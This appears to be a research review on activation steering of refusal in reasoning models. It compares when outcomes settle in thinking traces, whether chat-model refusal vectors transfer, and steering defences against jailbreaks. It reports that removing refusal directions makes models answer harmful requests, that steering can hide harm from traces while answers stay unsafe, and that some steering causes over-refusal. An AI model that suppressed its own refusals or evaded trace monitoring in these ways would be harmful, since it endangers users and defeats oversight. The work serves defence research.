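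The first-token probe could be this accurate even if the trace determines the outcome on the few open prompts, so both groups could be right about the same model.

An outcome that settles in the first sentence is also consistent with one that settles within the first fifth of the trace. In a trace of 50 sentences, the first fifth is ten sentences, including the opening one that matters so much in the distilled models.

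The two studies differ in method as well as in prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning after each cut, while Ri and colleagues sampled final answers straight from the shortened trace. The test by Ri and colleagues shows that the model would answer consistently if it stopped there, but more thinking could still change the answer. In a separate test, they found that compliance tended to rise in most of their models as they allowed more of the trace. Some outcomes must therefore change after the first fifth of the trace, so "rationalisation" is too strong a word for the later thinking.

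### Recovery from disturbed reasoning

A defender who starts steering in the middle of a trace also has to account for the possibility that the model may return to its earlier course. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured this recovery on mathematics, science and logic problems. They interrupted the traces of nine models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, some added noise, such as an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph, and others were meant to mislead the model with a false fact or a wrong step. The model then continued from the altered trace eight times, and they counted it as recovered if at least five of the answers were correct.

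The models nearly always recovered from the disturbances, though the smallest did so less reliably than the larger ones. Early disturbances did more damage than late ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in an undisturbed trace express doubt, but this share jumped after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Unlike the other disturbances, paraphrasing removed many of the existing doubts, and the model continued in the same confident style, with doubt in under 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy the most consistently, even though it did not change the content. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a piece of unrelated reasoning raised the recovery rate by 21 percentage points when the disturbance came early and by 7 points when it came late.

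Recovering from the unrelated paragraph also made the rest of the trace 57% longer in the Llama-8B distillation and 124% longer in the Qwen-7B one.

Applying these results to refusal requires care. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, so each model tended strongly to return to the right answer. With a harmful request, a model may tend just as strongly to help, and it would then recover by reasoning its way past the safety concern. Macar and colleagues saw a related effect in their blackmail scenario. When they removed a sentence, its content often came back later in the trace, and planning statements were among the hardest to get rid of.

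Models may recover less easily from steering than from inserted text. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from another context had much smaller effects than sentences the model had produced at that point. A steered model writes every sentence itself, and the vector can stay active throughout. A short burst of steering in mid-trace is more like the disturbances that models recover from.

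### When steering has to begin

For the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, steering should begin no later than the first thinking token. When a prompt could lead to either refusal or compliance, the first sentence often determines which, so a vector added after it would have to counteract text that already favors one outcome. The first-token steering of Yang, Yu and colleagues supports an early start, as does their finding that forcing a single safety-related word as the first token lowered the attack success rate from 49% to 20% in the 7B model and from 37% to 4% in the 8B model. A defender might therefore steer only the opening sentence.

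A defender has more time to steer GPT-OSS-20B. Outcomes that are still open settle gradually, and more of the model's changes of stance affect the answer, so steering that begins partway through the reasoning could still work. Waiting for the closing tokens looks like a mistake, because the answer varies almost not at all once the trace is complete.

The evidence for Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning is coarser. Their answers are already consistent after a fifth of the trace, but nobody has published sentence-by-sentence results for these models that would show how much earlier the outcome settles. Steering from the first token is therefore safer. It also lets the model write its whole trace under steering, which matters because Yang, Meier and colleagues found steering far more effective when the trace could change in response.

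All of this timing evidence comes from prompts whose outcomes vary naturally between samples, but outcomes may not vary at all on the prompts that worry a defender most. Qwen3-8B, for example, complied with most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts. If every sampled trace for a prompt ends in compliance, weak steering has no safe trace to select. The vector has to make the model write reasoning that it would hardly ever write unsteered, and resampling can't show when steering would have to start or whether it could work.

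## Whether a chat model's refusal direction carries over to thinking

Most published refusal directions come from chat models, and defenders would save a lot of work if they could reuse them for reasoning models. A direction can "carry over" in three senses. First, the extraction method might also work on a reasoning model, so that subtracting one average activation from another gives a vector that controls refusal. Second, a vector taken at the end of the prompt might work when added to thinking tokens. Third, a vector taken from a chat model might work unchanged in a related reasoning model.

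Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a reasoning model might have a usable refusal direction that has little in common with the one in the related chat model.

### The same method in a reasoning model

Yang, Meier and colleagues applied the standard method to the Llama-8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They computed one vector at the end-of-instruction token and another at the end-of-thinking token, using 100 harmful instructions that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones. Then they steered the model away from refusal on another 100 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. They varied the thinking trace and applied the vector with a negative strength at every token position in the prompt, the trace and the answer.

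| Vector taken from | Thinking trace | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of instruction | Original wording, held fixed | 39% |
| End of thinking | Original wording, held fixed | 43% |
| End of instruction | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

It made almost no difference which token the vector came from. The gap between 39% and 43% is well within chance for 100 requests.

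Keeping the wording of the trace fixed shows what the vector can do without changing the text. The model still has a refusing trace in its context when it responds, and about 60% of the refusals survive. When Yang, Meier and colleagues deleted the trace, only 30% survived, which suggests that the written reasoning helps maintain the refusal. But some of the model's refusals may depend on thinking even without steering, so deleting the trace could explain part of the drop by itself. They didn't report how often the unsteered model refuses when it has no trace.

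Steering had the largest effect when the model wrote a new trace under it. The effect was 55 percentage points larger than with the same vector and the old wording, so the vector seems to work mostly by changing what the model writes. To test whether the new text was enough by itself, the researchers gave it to the unsteered model, which answered 48% of the requests. Nearly half of the requests were therefore refused again without the vector, even though the trace leaned toward helping.

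The vector and the text also seem to reinforce each other. If the vector overturned 39% of refusals and the text independently overturned 48%, the two together would overturn 1 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 68%, but the measured rate was 94%. The comparison is rough because the 39% comes from a vector working against a refusing trace.

These figures come from one distilled model using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt produced one trace per condition. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, for some prompts, the same model's outcome depends on which trace it happens to write, and greedy decoding hides that variation. The 39% and 43% are also the best results across all the layers tried, measured on the test prompts themselves, so they probably overstate slightly how well the vector works.

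The experiment shows that a vector works much better when the thinking trace can change. It doesn't show that adding the vector only during thinking would be enough, because no condition steered the thinking tokens alone.

Across four reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction works less reliably than in chat models and typically lowers scores on benign reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The extraction method still finds a vector with a large effect on refusal, but that vector is less cleanly separated from the model's other abilities than in chat models.

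### Prompt vectors and thinking vectors

Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted two vectors from each model, one by averaging activations over the template tokens at the end of the prompt and the other by averaging over every token in the thinking trace. Both contrast refusal with compliance within a set of harmful and borderline prompts, so they should be less confounded with harmfulness than a vector that contrasts harmful instructions with harmless ones. For the thinking vector, the researchers sorted individual traces, rather than prompts, into refusals and compliance, so one prompt could supply traces to both groups.

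The prompt and thinking vectors generally had low cosine similarity, yet removing either one reduced refusals in all four models. Removing a vector meant setting each activation's component along it to zero at every token position. The test used 24 prompts that all the models normally refuse. In the Llama-8B distillation, removing the thinking vector was far more effective, with an average compliance score of 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for the prompt vector. In the other three models, removing the prompt vector gave scores 0.04 to 0.11 higher, a difference too small to mean much with 24 prompts.

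On the full test set of 487 prompts, the two vectors gave refusal rates within four percentage points of each other in those three models. In the Llama-8B distillation, the refusal rate fell from 39% to 0.4% with the thinking vector but only to 10% with the prompt vector.

Removing the prompt vector from GPT-OSS-20B caused 40% of generations on the 24 prompts to never finish, with some traces stuck in loops or reduced to gibberish. With the thinking vector removed, 4% never finished, compared with 2% with no intervention. A vector taken from thinking tokens may therefore disturb thinking less, although the other models showed no such gap.

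A vector taken at the end of the prompt can influence refusal in a model that thinks. It is unclear whether it does so by acting on the thinking tokens, because the researchers also removed it from the prompt and the answer. They chose each vector's layer by how well removing the vector worked. Joad and colleagues tuned adding and removing separately in a Llama 3 chat model and ended up with different layers and different template tokens for the two, so a defender who wants to add refusal may need a different layer from the one that works best for removing it.

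Averaging over whole traces has another drawback. Traces that end in refusal talk about laws and consequences, while traces that end in compliance talk about methods, so the resulting vector could capture any of these differences in topic. Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, took vectors from individual sentences instead. They collected traces from four reasoning models on about 500 harmful prompts and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label more than 50,000 sentences with 20 behaviours, such as flagging the prompt as harmful, stating a legal concern or intending to refuse. The vector for a behaviour is the difference in means between sentences that show it and sentences that don't.

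The vectors for one model were built from its activations on labelled sentences from all four models. These vectors detected the behaviours better than vectors built only from the model's own sentences. A defender can therefore build vectors using other models' traces, which is useful for a model that rarely refuses. This doesn't mean that a vector can transfer between models, since every activation came from the model to be steered.

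The labels also suggest which behaviours would be worth adding. Chacón Menke and colleagues measured how much the harmfulness of final answers differed, in standard deviations, between traces with and without each behaviour.

| Behaviour in the trace | Difference in harmfulness of the answer |
|---|---|
| Suggests a safe alternative | −1.45 |
| Intends to refuse | −1.36 |
| Speculates about the user's motive | −1.26 |
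| Flags the prompt as harmful | −0.82 |
| States a safety concern | −0.42 |
| States a legal concern | −0.32 |
| Details a harmful method | +1.28 |

Traces that raise safety or legal concerns lead to only slightly safer answers, which fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that a concern can appear in a trace and then disappear without affecting the outcome. Based on these numbers, a vector for intending to refuse seems more promising than one for voicing concern. But a model that is already going to refuse will naturally suggest alternatives, so suggesting alternatives could be strongly associated with safer answers even if adding that behaviour didn't make answers safer.

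Chacón Menke and colleagues steered in the direction a defence needs, adding the vectors to the Llama-8B distillation while it reasoned about a prompt it had originally answered harmfully. The steered reasoning showed the safety behaviours. They typically used strengths between 1 and 2, and warned that an effect may take several sentences to appear in the text and that higher strengths might make the text incoherent. They illustrated the steering with a single prompt and gave no attack success rate or over-refusal rate, so the result establishes little beyond the fact that vectors from thinking sentences can change thinking.

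In their detection results, the vector for flagging a prompt as harmful matched the activations during the first few tokens of the trace on a harmless question about a gift for a child, and then the match faded. They saw the same pattern on other safe prompts and suggest it may be an initial screening step. If a gate used this vector at the first thinking tokens to decide when to steer, it could trigger on ordinary requests.

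### Vectors from a chat model

Yang, Yu and colleagues extracted refusal vectors from two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used them to steer the corresponding DeepSeek-R1 distillations toward and away from refusal. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench.

| Reasoning model | Steered away from refusal | Unsteered | Steered toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
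| Llama-8B distillation | 75% | 45% | 21% |
| Qwen-7B distillation | 87% | 59% | 27% |

The most convincing result is that the vectors reduce harmful answers and reversing their sign increases them. If the vectors merely disrupted the models, changing the sign shouldn't produce the opposite effect.

Neither reasoning model was trained from the chat model it was paired with. The Llama distillation was trained from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, before any chat training, and the Qwen distillation from a mathematics model. If anything, this makes the result more impressive, because both models in each pair had changed from the earlier model they share.

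Yang, Yu and colleagues also computed their vectors differently from the usual difference in means. They first rewrote harmful prompts as near-identical harmless ones, for instance by changing "firearms" to "tools". They used these pairs to find the 200 attention heads that most affect whether the chat model opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", or with "Sure". They then switched those heads off, recorded how the activations changed at each layer, and subtracted the change carried over from the layer before. The result is roughly what the heads contribute to a refusal at each layer. No published study seems to have repeated the test with the more widely used difference-in-means vectors from chat models, so it is unclear whether those would work equally well.

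Since the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the opening word, one would expect the vectors to affect mainly that word. Both distillations nearly always start thinking with words such as "Okay", so the vectors must either influence more than the opening word or make the models open with an apology that they would normally never write there. An attack success rate can't show which of these happens.

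The published description of this two-way test doesn't specify the token positions, so the prompt may have been steered along with the thinking. Their experiment at the first generated token is more informative, because steering only the start of the trace with the same vectors lowered attack success. But in that experiment the steering strength also depended on the chat model. It was set by a small network trained to predict how far the reasoning model's refusal signal fell short of the chat model's, so the intervention was designed to restore the chat model's level of refusal.

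Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that refusal directions don't always transfer between versions of a model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved difference-in-means vectors between three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and the fully trained Instruct model. Each vector was added on harmless prompts to induce refusal and removed on harmful prompts to suppress it. Without steering, the fine-tuned and Instruct models refused at most 1% of the harmless prompts and at least 98% of the harmful ones. The figures in brackets are for the steered model's own vector.

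| Vector from | Steered model | Harmless prompts refused after adding | Harmful prompts refused after removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Fine-tuned | 85% (100%) | 99% (79%) |
| Fine-tuned | Instruct | 98% (100%) | 36% (1%) |
| Base | Instruct | 8% (100%) | 95% (1%) |

The base model's vector almost stopped inducing refusal after the model's full chat training, but supervised fine-tuning alone weakened this effect much less. The vector had very low cosine similarity with the vectors from both later versions of the model. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations went through supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and no reinforcement learning, which may be one reason related vectors still work in them. Transfer could be harder in a reasoning model with extensive reinforcement learning, such as GPT-OSS-20B, which these experiments don't cover.

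Directions for behaviours other than refusal can survive reasoning training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took vectors for backtracking (stopping to reconsider) from a base model and added them to the reasoning model trained from it. They induced backtracking about as well as the reasoning model's own vectors. The base model never backtracked, even when either set was added. A direction can therefore exist in both models but affect behaviour in only one, so finding a chat model's refusal vector in a reasoning model wouldn't by itself show that steering with it changes refusal.

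### Adding is not the reverse of subtracting

Yamaguchi et al. and Yang, Meier et al. only weakened refusal. A vector that removes refusal when subtracted may not restore it when added, because that depends on how the model produces a refusal.

If either of two signals is enough to make a model refuse, adding one causes a refusal, but removing one when both are present doesn't prevent it, because the other remains. If the model refuses only when both signals are present, removing one prevents a refusal, but adding one has no effect unless the other is already there. Experiments that remove one signal would therefore underestimate how much that signal contributes to refusal in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

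Chat models often behave like the first case. Joad and colleagues tested adding and removing directions on 200 prompts, 50 each that a model had correctly refused, wrongly refused, correctly answered and wrongly answered. Adding any of their 11 directions pushed the refusal rate toward 100%. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that it would turn down for other reasons, such as being incomplete or beyond its abilities.

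Such different directions may have the same effect because they share some components. Joad and colleagues broke them down and found a shared core that appears in many kinds of refusal, plus components specific to a topic or style. Similarly, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal vectors computed in different ways worked through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. The choice of direction could matter more in a reasoning model, because a vector that produces requests for clarification might lead to different reasoning from one that produces appeals to policy. Nobody seems to have tested the 11 directions during thinking.

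Other chat-model results also suggest that adding refusal is easier than removing it. The vector that Du and colleagues moved from the fine-tuned model to the Instruct model induced refusal almost perfectly but removed it only partly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) notes that researchers usually add a refusal vector at a single layer but have to remove it at every layer.

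In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite imbalance. They gave chat models two-option questions with an instruction either to answer or to withhold the answer, then copied activations from one run into the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the activations at a single token position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time. Copying one position in the other direction never produced a refusal, although the model then gave the correct answer only half the time. It took three positions to stop the answers completely and produce refusals in 84% of cases.

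They also computed the average difference between the refusing and answering runs and used it as a steering vector. Adding the vector suppressed answers more readily than it produced coherent refusals. In a Gemma model, subtracting it could restore correct answers, but adding it didn't produce explicit refusals. In two larger Qwen models, adding or subtracting it had little effect, even though the difference between the runs was just as concentrated in one direction.

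These models were withholding harmless answers because they were instructed to, and Wang and colleagues had already found that instructed refusals are unusually hard to control with a few directions. Safety refusals may be easier to induce, but Liu and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they copied activations between runs on harmful prompts. Their results also raise the possibility that steering stops a model from helping without making it refuse, so defenders should check for this.

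For reasoning models, the best evidence on this comes from the two-way test by Yang, Yu and colleagues. Calculated as net changes from the attack success rates above, steering toward refusal prevented 53% of the harmful answers in the Llama-8B distillation and 54% in the Qwen-7B one, while steering away from refusal overturned 55% and 68% of the refusals. The two effects are about equal in the Llama model, and subtraction is somewhat stronger in the Qwen model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also ran a two-way test, adding and subtracting a direction learned through safety training in Qwen3-8B. So a large imbalance isn't inevitable in reasoning models, but too few have been tested to safely predict from a subtraction result how well adding the direction would work as a defence.

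Another weakness in much of the evidence for adding the vector is that researchers add it to harmless prompts and count the resulting refusals as successes. Du and colleagues did this, as did *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), where vectors found by two different methods induced refusal in every chat model tested. For a defender, those refusals are over-refusals. A useful vector has to affect harmful requests more than harmless ones, but in Joad and colleagues' chat models the two refusal rates rose together for every direction. Steering all requests with such a vector would increase refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, unless the thinking phase gives the model a chance to tell them apart.

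In a reasoning model, the effect of a refusal vector may also depend on the trace, which chat models don't have. A trace that leads toward refusal makes the refusal harder to remove, and a trace that leads toward helping may likewise make a refusal harder to induce. The last condition tested by Yang, Meier and colleagues hints at this, because with a trace written toward helping, the unsteered model answered 48% of requests that it would otherwise have refused. To test it properly, researchers would have to take harmful requests that a reasoning model answers, add a refusal vector while holding the helpful trace fixed, and compare the result with adding the vector while letting the model rewrite the trace.

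## Trials of steering as a defence

A full test of the defence would add a safety vector while a reasoning model thinks, then measure both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate. Most published trials steer the prompt instead. Only two substantial trials edit thinking tokens, and each edits a single token near the start of the trace. Nobody seems to have steered toward refusal throughout the thinking phase and reported both rates.

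Trials that steer the prompt are still relevant because the model writes its whole reasoning trace after the edit. But some of their gains come mostly from a written safety instruction, and others can only come from changing one word.

### Turning a safety prompt into a vector

A developer can make a model safer just by telling it to be careful. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a vector from such an instruction. It puts one reminder in the system message and another after the user's request, both telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. The last token of the prompt can attend to these reminders, so its activation changes.

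They recorded that activation for 1,000 harmful requests, with and without the reminders, and subtracted the averages at each layer:

v = mean(with safety prompt) − mean(without safety prompt).

Both averages cover the same requests, so the topics of the requests largely cancel out. What remains is the average effect of the safety prompt, which need not match a refusal direction or a harmfulness direction. The defended model gets the safety prompt and the vector together. If h' is the activation with the safety prompt in place, the steered activation is

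h'' = h' + αv.

Zheng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B at layer 20 with α = 0.5. The prompt already shifts the last token's activation by v on average, so adding 0.5v makes that shift about one and a half times as large. They tested layers and steering strengths on 200 more harmful requests from the same dataset, STAR-1.

Self-Guard gives the layers and steering strengths for each model but not the token positions. Its formula describes an edit to the last prompt token, while its text describes amplifying the vector during inference, which could include every thinking token. Its results therefore can't show whether steering the thinking itself works.

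The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The last column is the part of the total reduction that came from adding the vector.

| Benchmark | No defence | Safety prompt alone | Prompt and vector | Vector's share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 35.5% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 18% |
| SORRY-Bench | 53.9% | 22.7% | 16.6% | 16% |
| FORTRESS | 52.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 9% |
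| PAIR | 53.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 8% |
| WildJailbreak | 40.3% | 10.4% | 8.0% | 7% |

On HarmBench, the rate fell by 30.5 points, 25 from the safety prompt and 5.5 from the vector. In the 4B and 14B models, the vector accounted for 5% to 20% of the drop on HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

The vector looks weak by these shares partly because its effect was counted after the prompt's. Of the failures that remained with the prompt, the vector removed about half on HarmBench and a quarter on WildJailbreak, which is probably too large a reduction to be due to chance on test sets of 400 and 2,000 prompts. The published comparison has no condition with the vector alone, which might prevent many of the same failures as the prompt. It also has no control with a random vector of the same size.

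The cost to reasoning was small, unlike that of AlphaSteer, another steering method in the same comparison, which sharply lowered the mathematics scores.

| Qwen3-8B | No defence | Safety prompt alone | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| MATH 500 | 92.2% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.0% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| XSTest (F1) | 0.831 | 0.926 | 0.920 |

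The XSTest F1 score is higher when a model refuses the harmful prompts in the set and answers the harmless ones. It rose with the safety prompt and then fell when the vector was added, by 0.006 here and by 0.032 and 0.021 in the 4B and 14B models. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, it can improve even if the model refuses more harmless prompts, so it can't replace the over-refusal rate.

Anyone with the model's weights can instead fine-tune it on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples. In the same comparison, this reduced Qwen3-8B's attack success rate to 0.5% on HarmBench, compared with 5.0% for Self-Guard, but only to 13.0% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.0% for Self-Guard.

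### Noticing a risk and acting on it

Zheng and colleagues attribute the vector's effect to a gap between noticing a risk and acting on it. They counted a model as aware of a risk if its thinking trace contained a word such as "harmful" or "illegal", and compared the share of aware traces with the refusal rate. With the safety prompt alone, nearly all of Qwen3-14B's traces on four difficult benchmarks showed awareness, but the model refused less often. The vector narrowed this gap.

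Such a gap surely exists, since Ri and colleagues found that safety concerns often appear in a trace without affecting the answer. But the count of awareness words probably exaggerates it, because the safety prompt itself contains two of them, "harmful" and "misleading". A model that only restates its instructions is therefore counted as having noticed a risk. In Zheng and colleagues' own example, the model restates its instructions in the trace and then goes on to help.

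A second measurement has a similar problem. Whenever an awareness word appeared, the researchers added up the probabilities that each of a set of refusal words would come next. The vector raised this total for every model and benchmark. However, the set includes "so", "therefore" and "thus", which can introduce a decision to help just as easily as a refusal. The lower attack success rates are better evidence than either measurement that the vector has an effect.

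### Unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers

A defence can also change the trace and the answer by different amounts. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the traces and answers of 15 reasoning models separately, using about 41,000 prompts per model. Two judge models rated each trace and answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) on 20 safety principles, such as physical harm and privacy. A trace or answer counts as unsafe if its worst score is at least 4, so the two can both be safe, both be unsafe, or differ in either direction.

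| Thinking trace | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe case |
| Unsafe | Safe | Leak |
| Safe | Unsafe | Escape |
| Safe | Safe | Safe case |

In one leak, a model that was asked about poisoning someone's food considered practical details in its trace and then refused. In one escape, a model that was asked for recipes from a video game reasoned harmlessly about the game's setting and then described real weapons.

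Leaks made up less than 1% of outputs in 13 of the 15 models, and escapes did in 14. The highest leak rate was 3.05%, in DeepMath-Zero-7B. Average severity was higher in the traces than in the answers for every model, by at most 0.03 on the five-point scale.

Leaks matter most to a defender who plans to steer at the end of thinking, because any harmful material is already in the trace by then. Escapes matter more to anyone monitoring the trace, because the trace contains no sign of them.

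### One direction for each safety principle

Li and colleagues then built a defence from the same 20 principles. For each principle, they took prompts on which the model's output had scored at least 4. They showed the same model the judge's explanation of what was wrong, had it write a safer version of each output, and kept the versions that scored 1. They averaged the activations from the original runs to get an unsafe centroid and those from the safer runs to get a safe centroid. The direction for the principle runs from the unsafe centroid to the safe one and is scaled to length 1.

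A gate decides which directions to use for a given prompt. For each principle, it computes

g = (distance from h to the safe centroid) − (distance from h to the unsafe centroid).

If g is positive, h lies closer to the unsafe centroid, and the gate switches that direction on. The steered activation is

h' = h + α‖h‖ × (sum of the active directions),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h.

Suppose that activations have two numbers, there are only two principles, and a prompt has h = (4, 3), which has length 5.

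| Principle | Safe centroid | Unsafe centroid | Distance to safe | Distance to unsafe | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | (1, 6) | (4, 2) | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Privacy | (5, 2) | (5, 9) | 1.4 | 6.1 | −4.7 |

The gate switches on only the direction for physical harm, (−0.6, 0.8). At α = 2, the setting Li and colleagues chose, the edit has length 10, twice the length of the activation h, so it largely replaces h. It moves h to (−2, 11), which is closer to the safe centroid for physical harm (a distance of 5.8) than to the unsafe one (10.8), but farther from the safe centroid than h was before the edit.

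Without the gate, the privacy direction (0, −1) would also apply and move the result to (−2, 1). This point is almost equally far from the two centroids for physical harm, so an irrelevant direction would undo most of the correction.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 held-out prompts from the sources they used to build the centroids and on 2,000 prompts from four new sources. The table gives the number of unsafe traces and answers before and after steering.

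| Prompts | Model | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| Held-out | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| Held-out | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| New sources | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| New sources | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
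| New sources | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

In the 7B distillation, traces and answers both improved by roughly 40% to 45%. On the held-out prompts, MiMo's traces improved far more than its answers. After steering, 161 answers were unsafe but only 54 traces were, so at least 107 outputs must have been escapes. MiMo's usual escape rate of 0.36% would give about seven. Steering seems to have removed the visible harm from many traces while leaving the answers unsafe, which would make this model harder to monitor.

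The 7B distillation's average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell from 74.4% to 72.7%, so it kept 97.7% of its original accuracy. The 1.5B model kept about 90% and lost 15 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. MiMo kept about 86% and lost 13 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

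They chose the settings with ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time. Each condition used only 20 prompts, so a single prompt can shift a result by 5 percentage points.

| Setting | Unsafe outputs, 1.5B model | Unsafe outputs, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| α = 2.0, gated, one edit in the prompt pass | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Same, with all 20 directions always on | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
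| Same as the gated setting, but over the first 8 generated tokens | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Steering at strengths below 2.0 had little effect, and at 2.5 part of the gain seen at 2.0 was lost. The gate made a large difference in the 1.5B model, where always-on steering helped with only one prompt. In the 7B model, gated steering helped with three more prompts than always-on steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

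Steering the first eight generated tokens, with a strength that decayed from token to token, left the 1.5B model slightly less safe than no steering. This appeared to be the best setting for the 7B model, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that they were often repetitive, off-topic or degenerate. The judge had scored them as safe because they contained nothing harmful. This is one of the few tests that steered several thinking tokens toward safety, but with 20 prompts and such a large edit, it provides little evidence about gentler steering.

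### What an edit at the last layer can change

Li and colleagues applied their edit once, during the prompt pass, at the output of the last layer. This position limits how their method could work, because a model uses that output only to compute probabilities for the next token, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *One Token Can Be Enough*.

Editing a prompt token therefore has no effect unless it is the last one, in which case the edit can change only the first token the model generates.

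Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a steered output can differ from the unsteered one only if the edit changes the first token, from which the model then continues. If their description is accurate, every improvement in the table of unsafe counts came from a different first token.

According to the description, the model continues decoding from the layer after the edit, but these models have no such layer, so the description may be inaccurate. If the edit was applied to the input of the last layer, later tokens could access it only in that layer. The edit could then directly influence the choice of later words, but still not the processing in earlier layers.

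The appendix is also inconsistent about which activations the gate uses. The gate averages over eight prompt tokens, which the appendix describes once as the first eight and once as the last eight. The last eight make more sense, because the first eight would carry almost no information about a long request.

The limit also makes the result of the strength ablation seem less reliable. The model rescales the final activation to a standard length before it scores possible words, so only the activation's direction matters. If only one steering direction is active and it is at right angles to h, raising α from 2.0 to 2.5 turns the steered activation by only 5 degrees. That might be enough to change the first word on a few prompts, but the lost gain could also be noise.

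*SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) used an edit with the same limit to stop models from repeating private information while they think. The tests gave a model a user's personal details and a question for which it was appropriate to use only some of them. A trace failed if it mentioned any other detail, even if the final answer left it out.

Batra and colleagues edited only the last prompt token, at the output of the last layer. They edited no thinking tokens, although their subtitle refers to steering toward leakage-free thinking. Their formula for the vector subtracts the average activation for traces without private details from the average for traces with them. Adding this vector with a positive strength would increase leakage, so they must have used a negative strength or written the formula with the wrong sign.

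| Model | Traces with private details | Usefulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 0.812 → 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.5% → 31.6% | 0.758 → 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 0.106 → 0.109 |

QwQ-32B is the most informative case, because the Llama model is an ordinary chat model prompted to reason and the DeepSeek model was nearly useless at the task with or without steering. Changing the probabilities of a single token could cause a fall of 13 points if the rest of the trace depends heavily on how it starts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often determines whether two DeepSeek-R1 distillations refuse or comply, so a similar effect on privacy is believable.

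### Editing a thinking token

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, tested steering during the thinking phase, mainly on the Llama-8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They let the model write the first three tokens of its trace normally, then used a gate to check the activation at the third token. If the activation suggested a harmful request, they added a safety vector at that token, in one layer, and let the model continue without further steering.

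To find the vector, they collected a safe and an unsafe trace for each of 170 prompts and took the difference in mean activations at the third thinking token. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the rest of a safe trace more likely and the rest of an unsafe trace less likely. At half strength, this training added 43 percentage points to the share of safe outputs on StrongREJECT, but at full strength the plain difference in means did about as well. The standard extraction method therefore produces a vector that works on a thinking token in this model.

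Zhang and colleagues counted an output as safe only if a guard model passed both the trace and the answer, so leaks count as failures. The figures in the table are averages of three runs. The harmless prompts are 500 everyday instructions.

| Llama-8B distillation | Safe outputs, StrongREJECT | Safe outputs, SORRY-Bench prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
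| Gated edit at the end of the prompt | 71.3% | 69.9% | 5.5% |
| Third thinking token, no gate | 82.1% | 75.1% | 10.7% |
| Third thinking token, gated | 82.1% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

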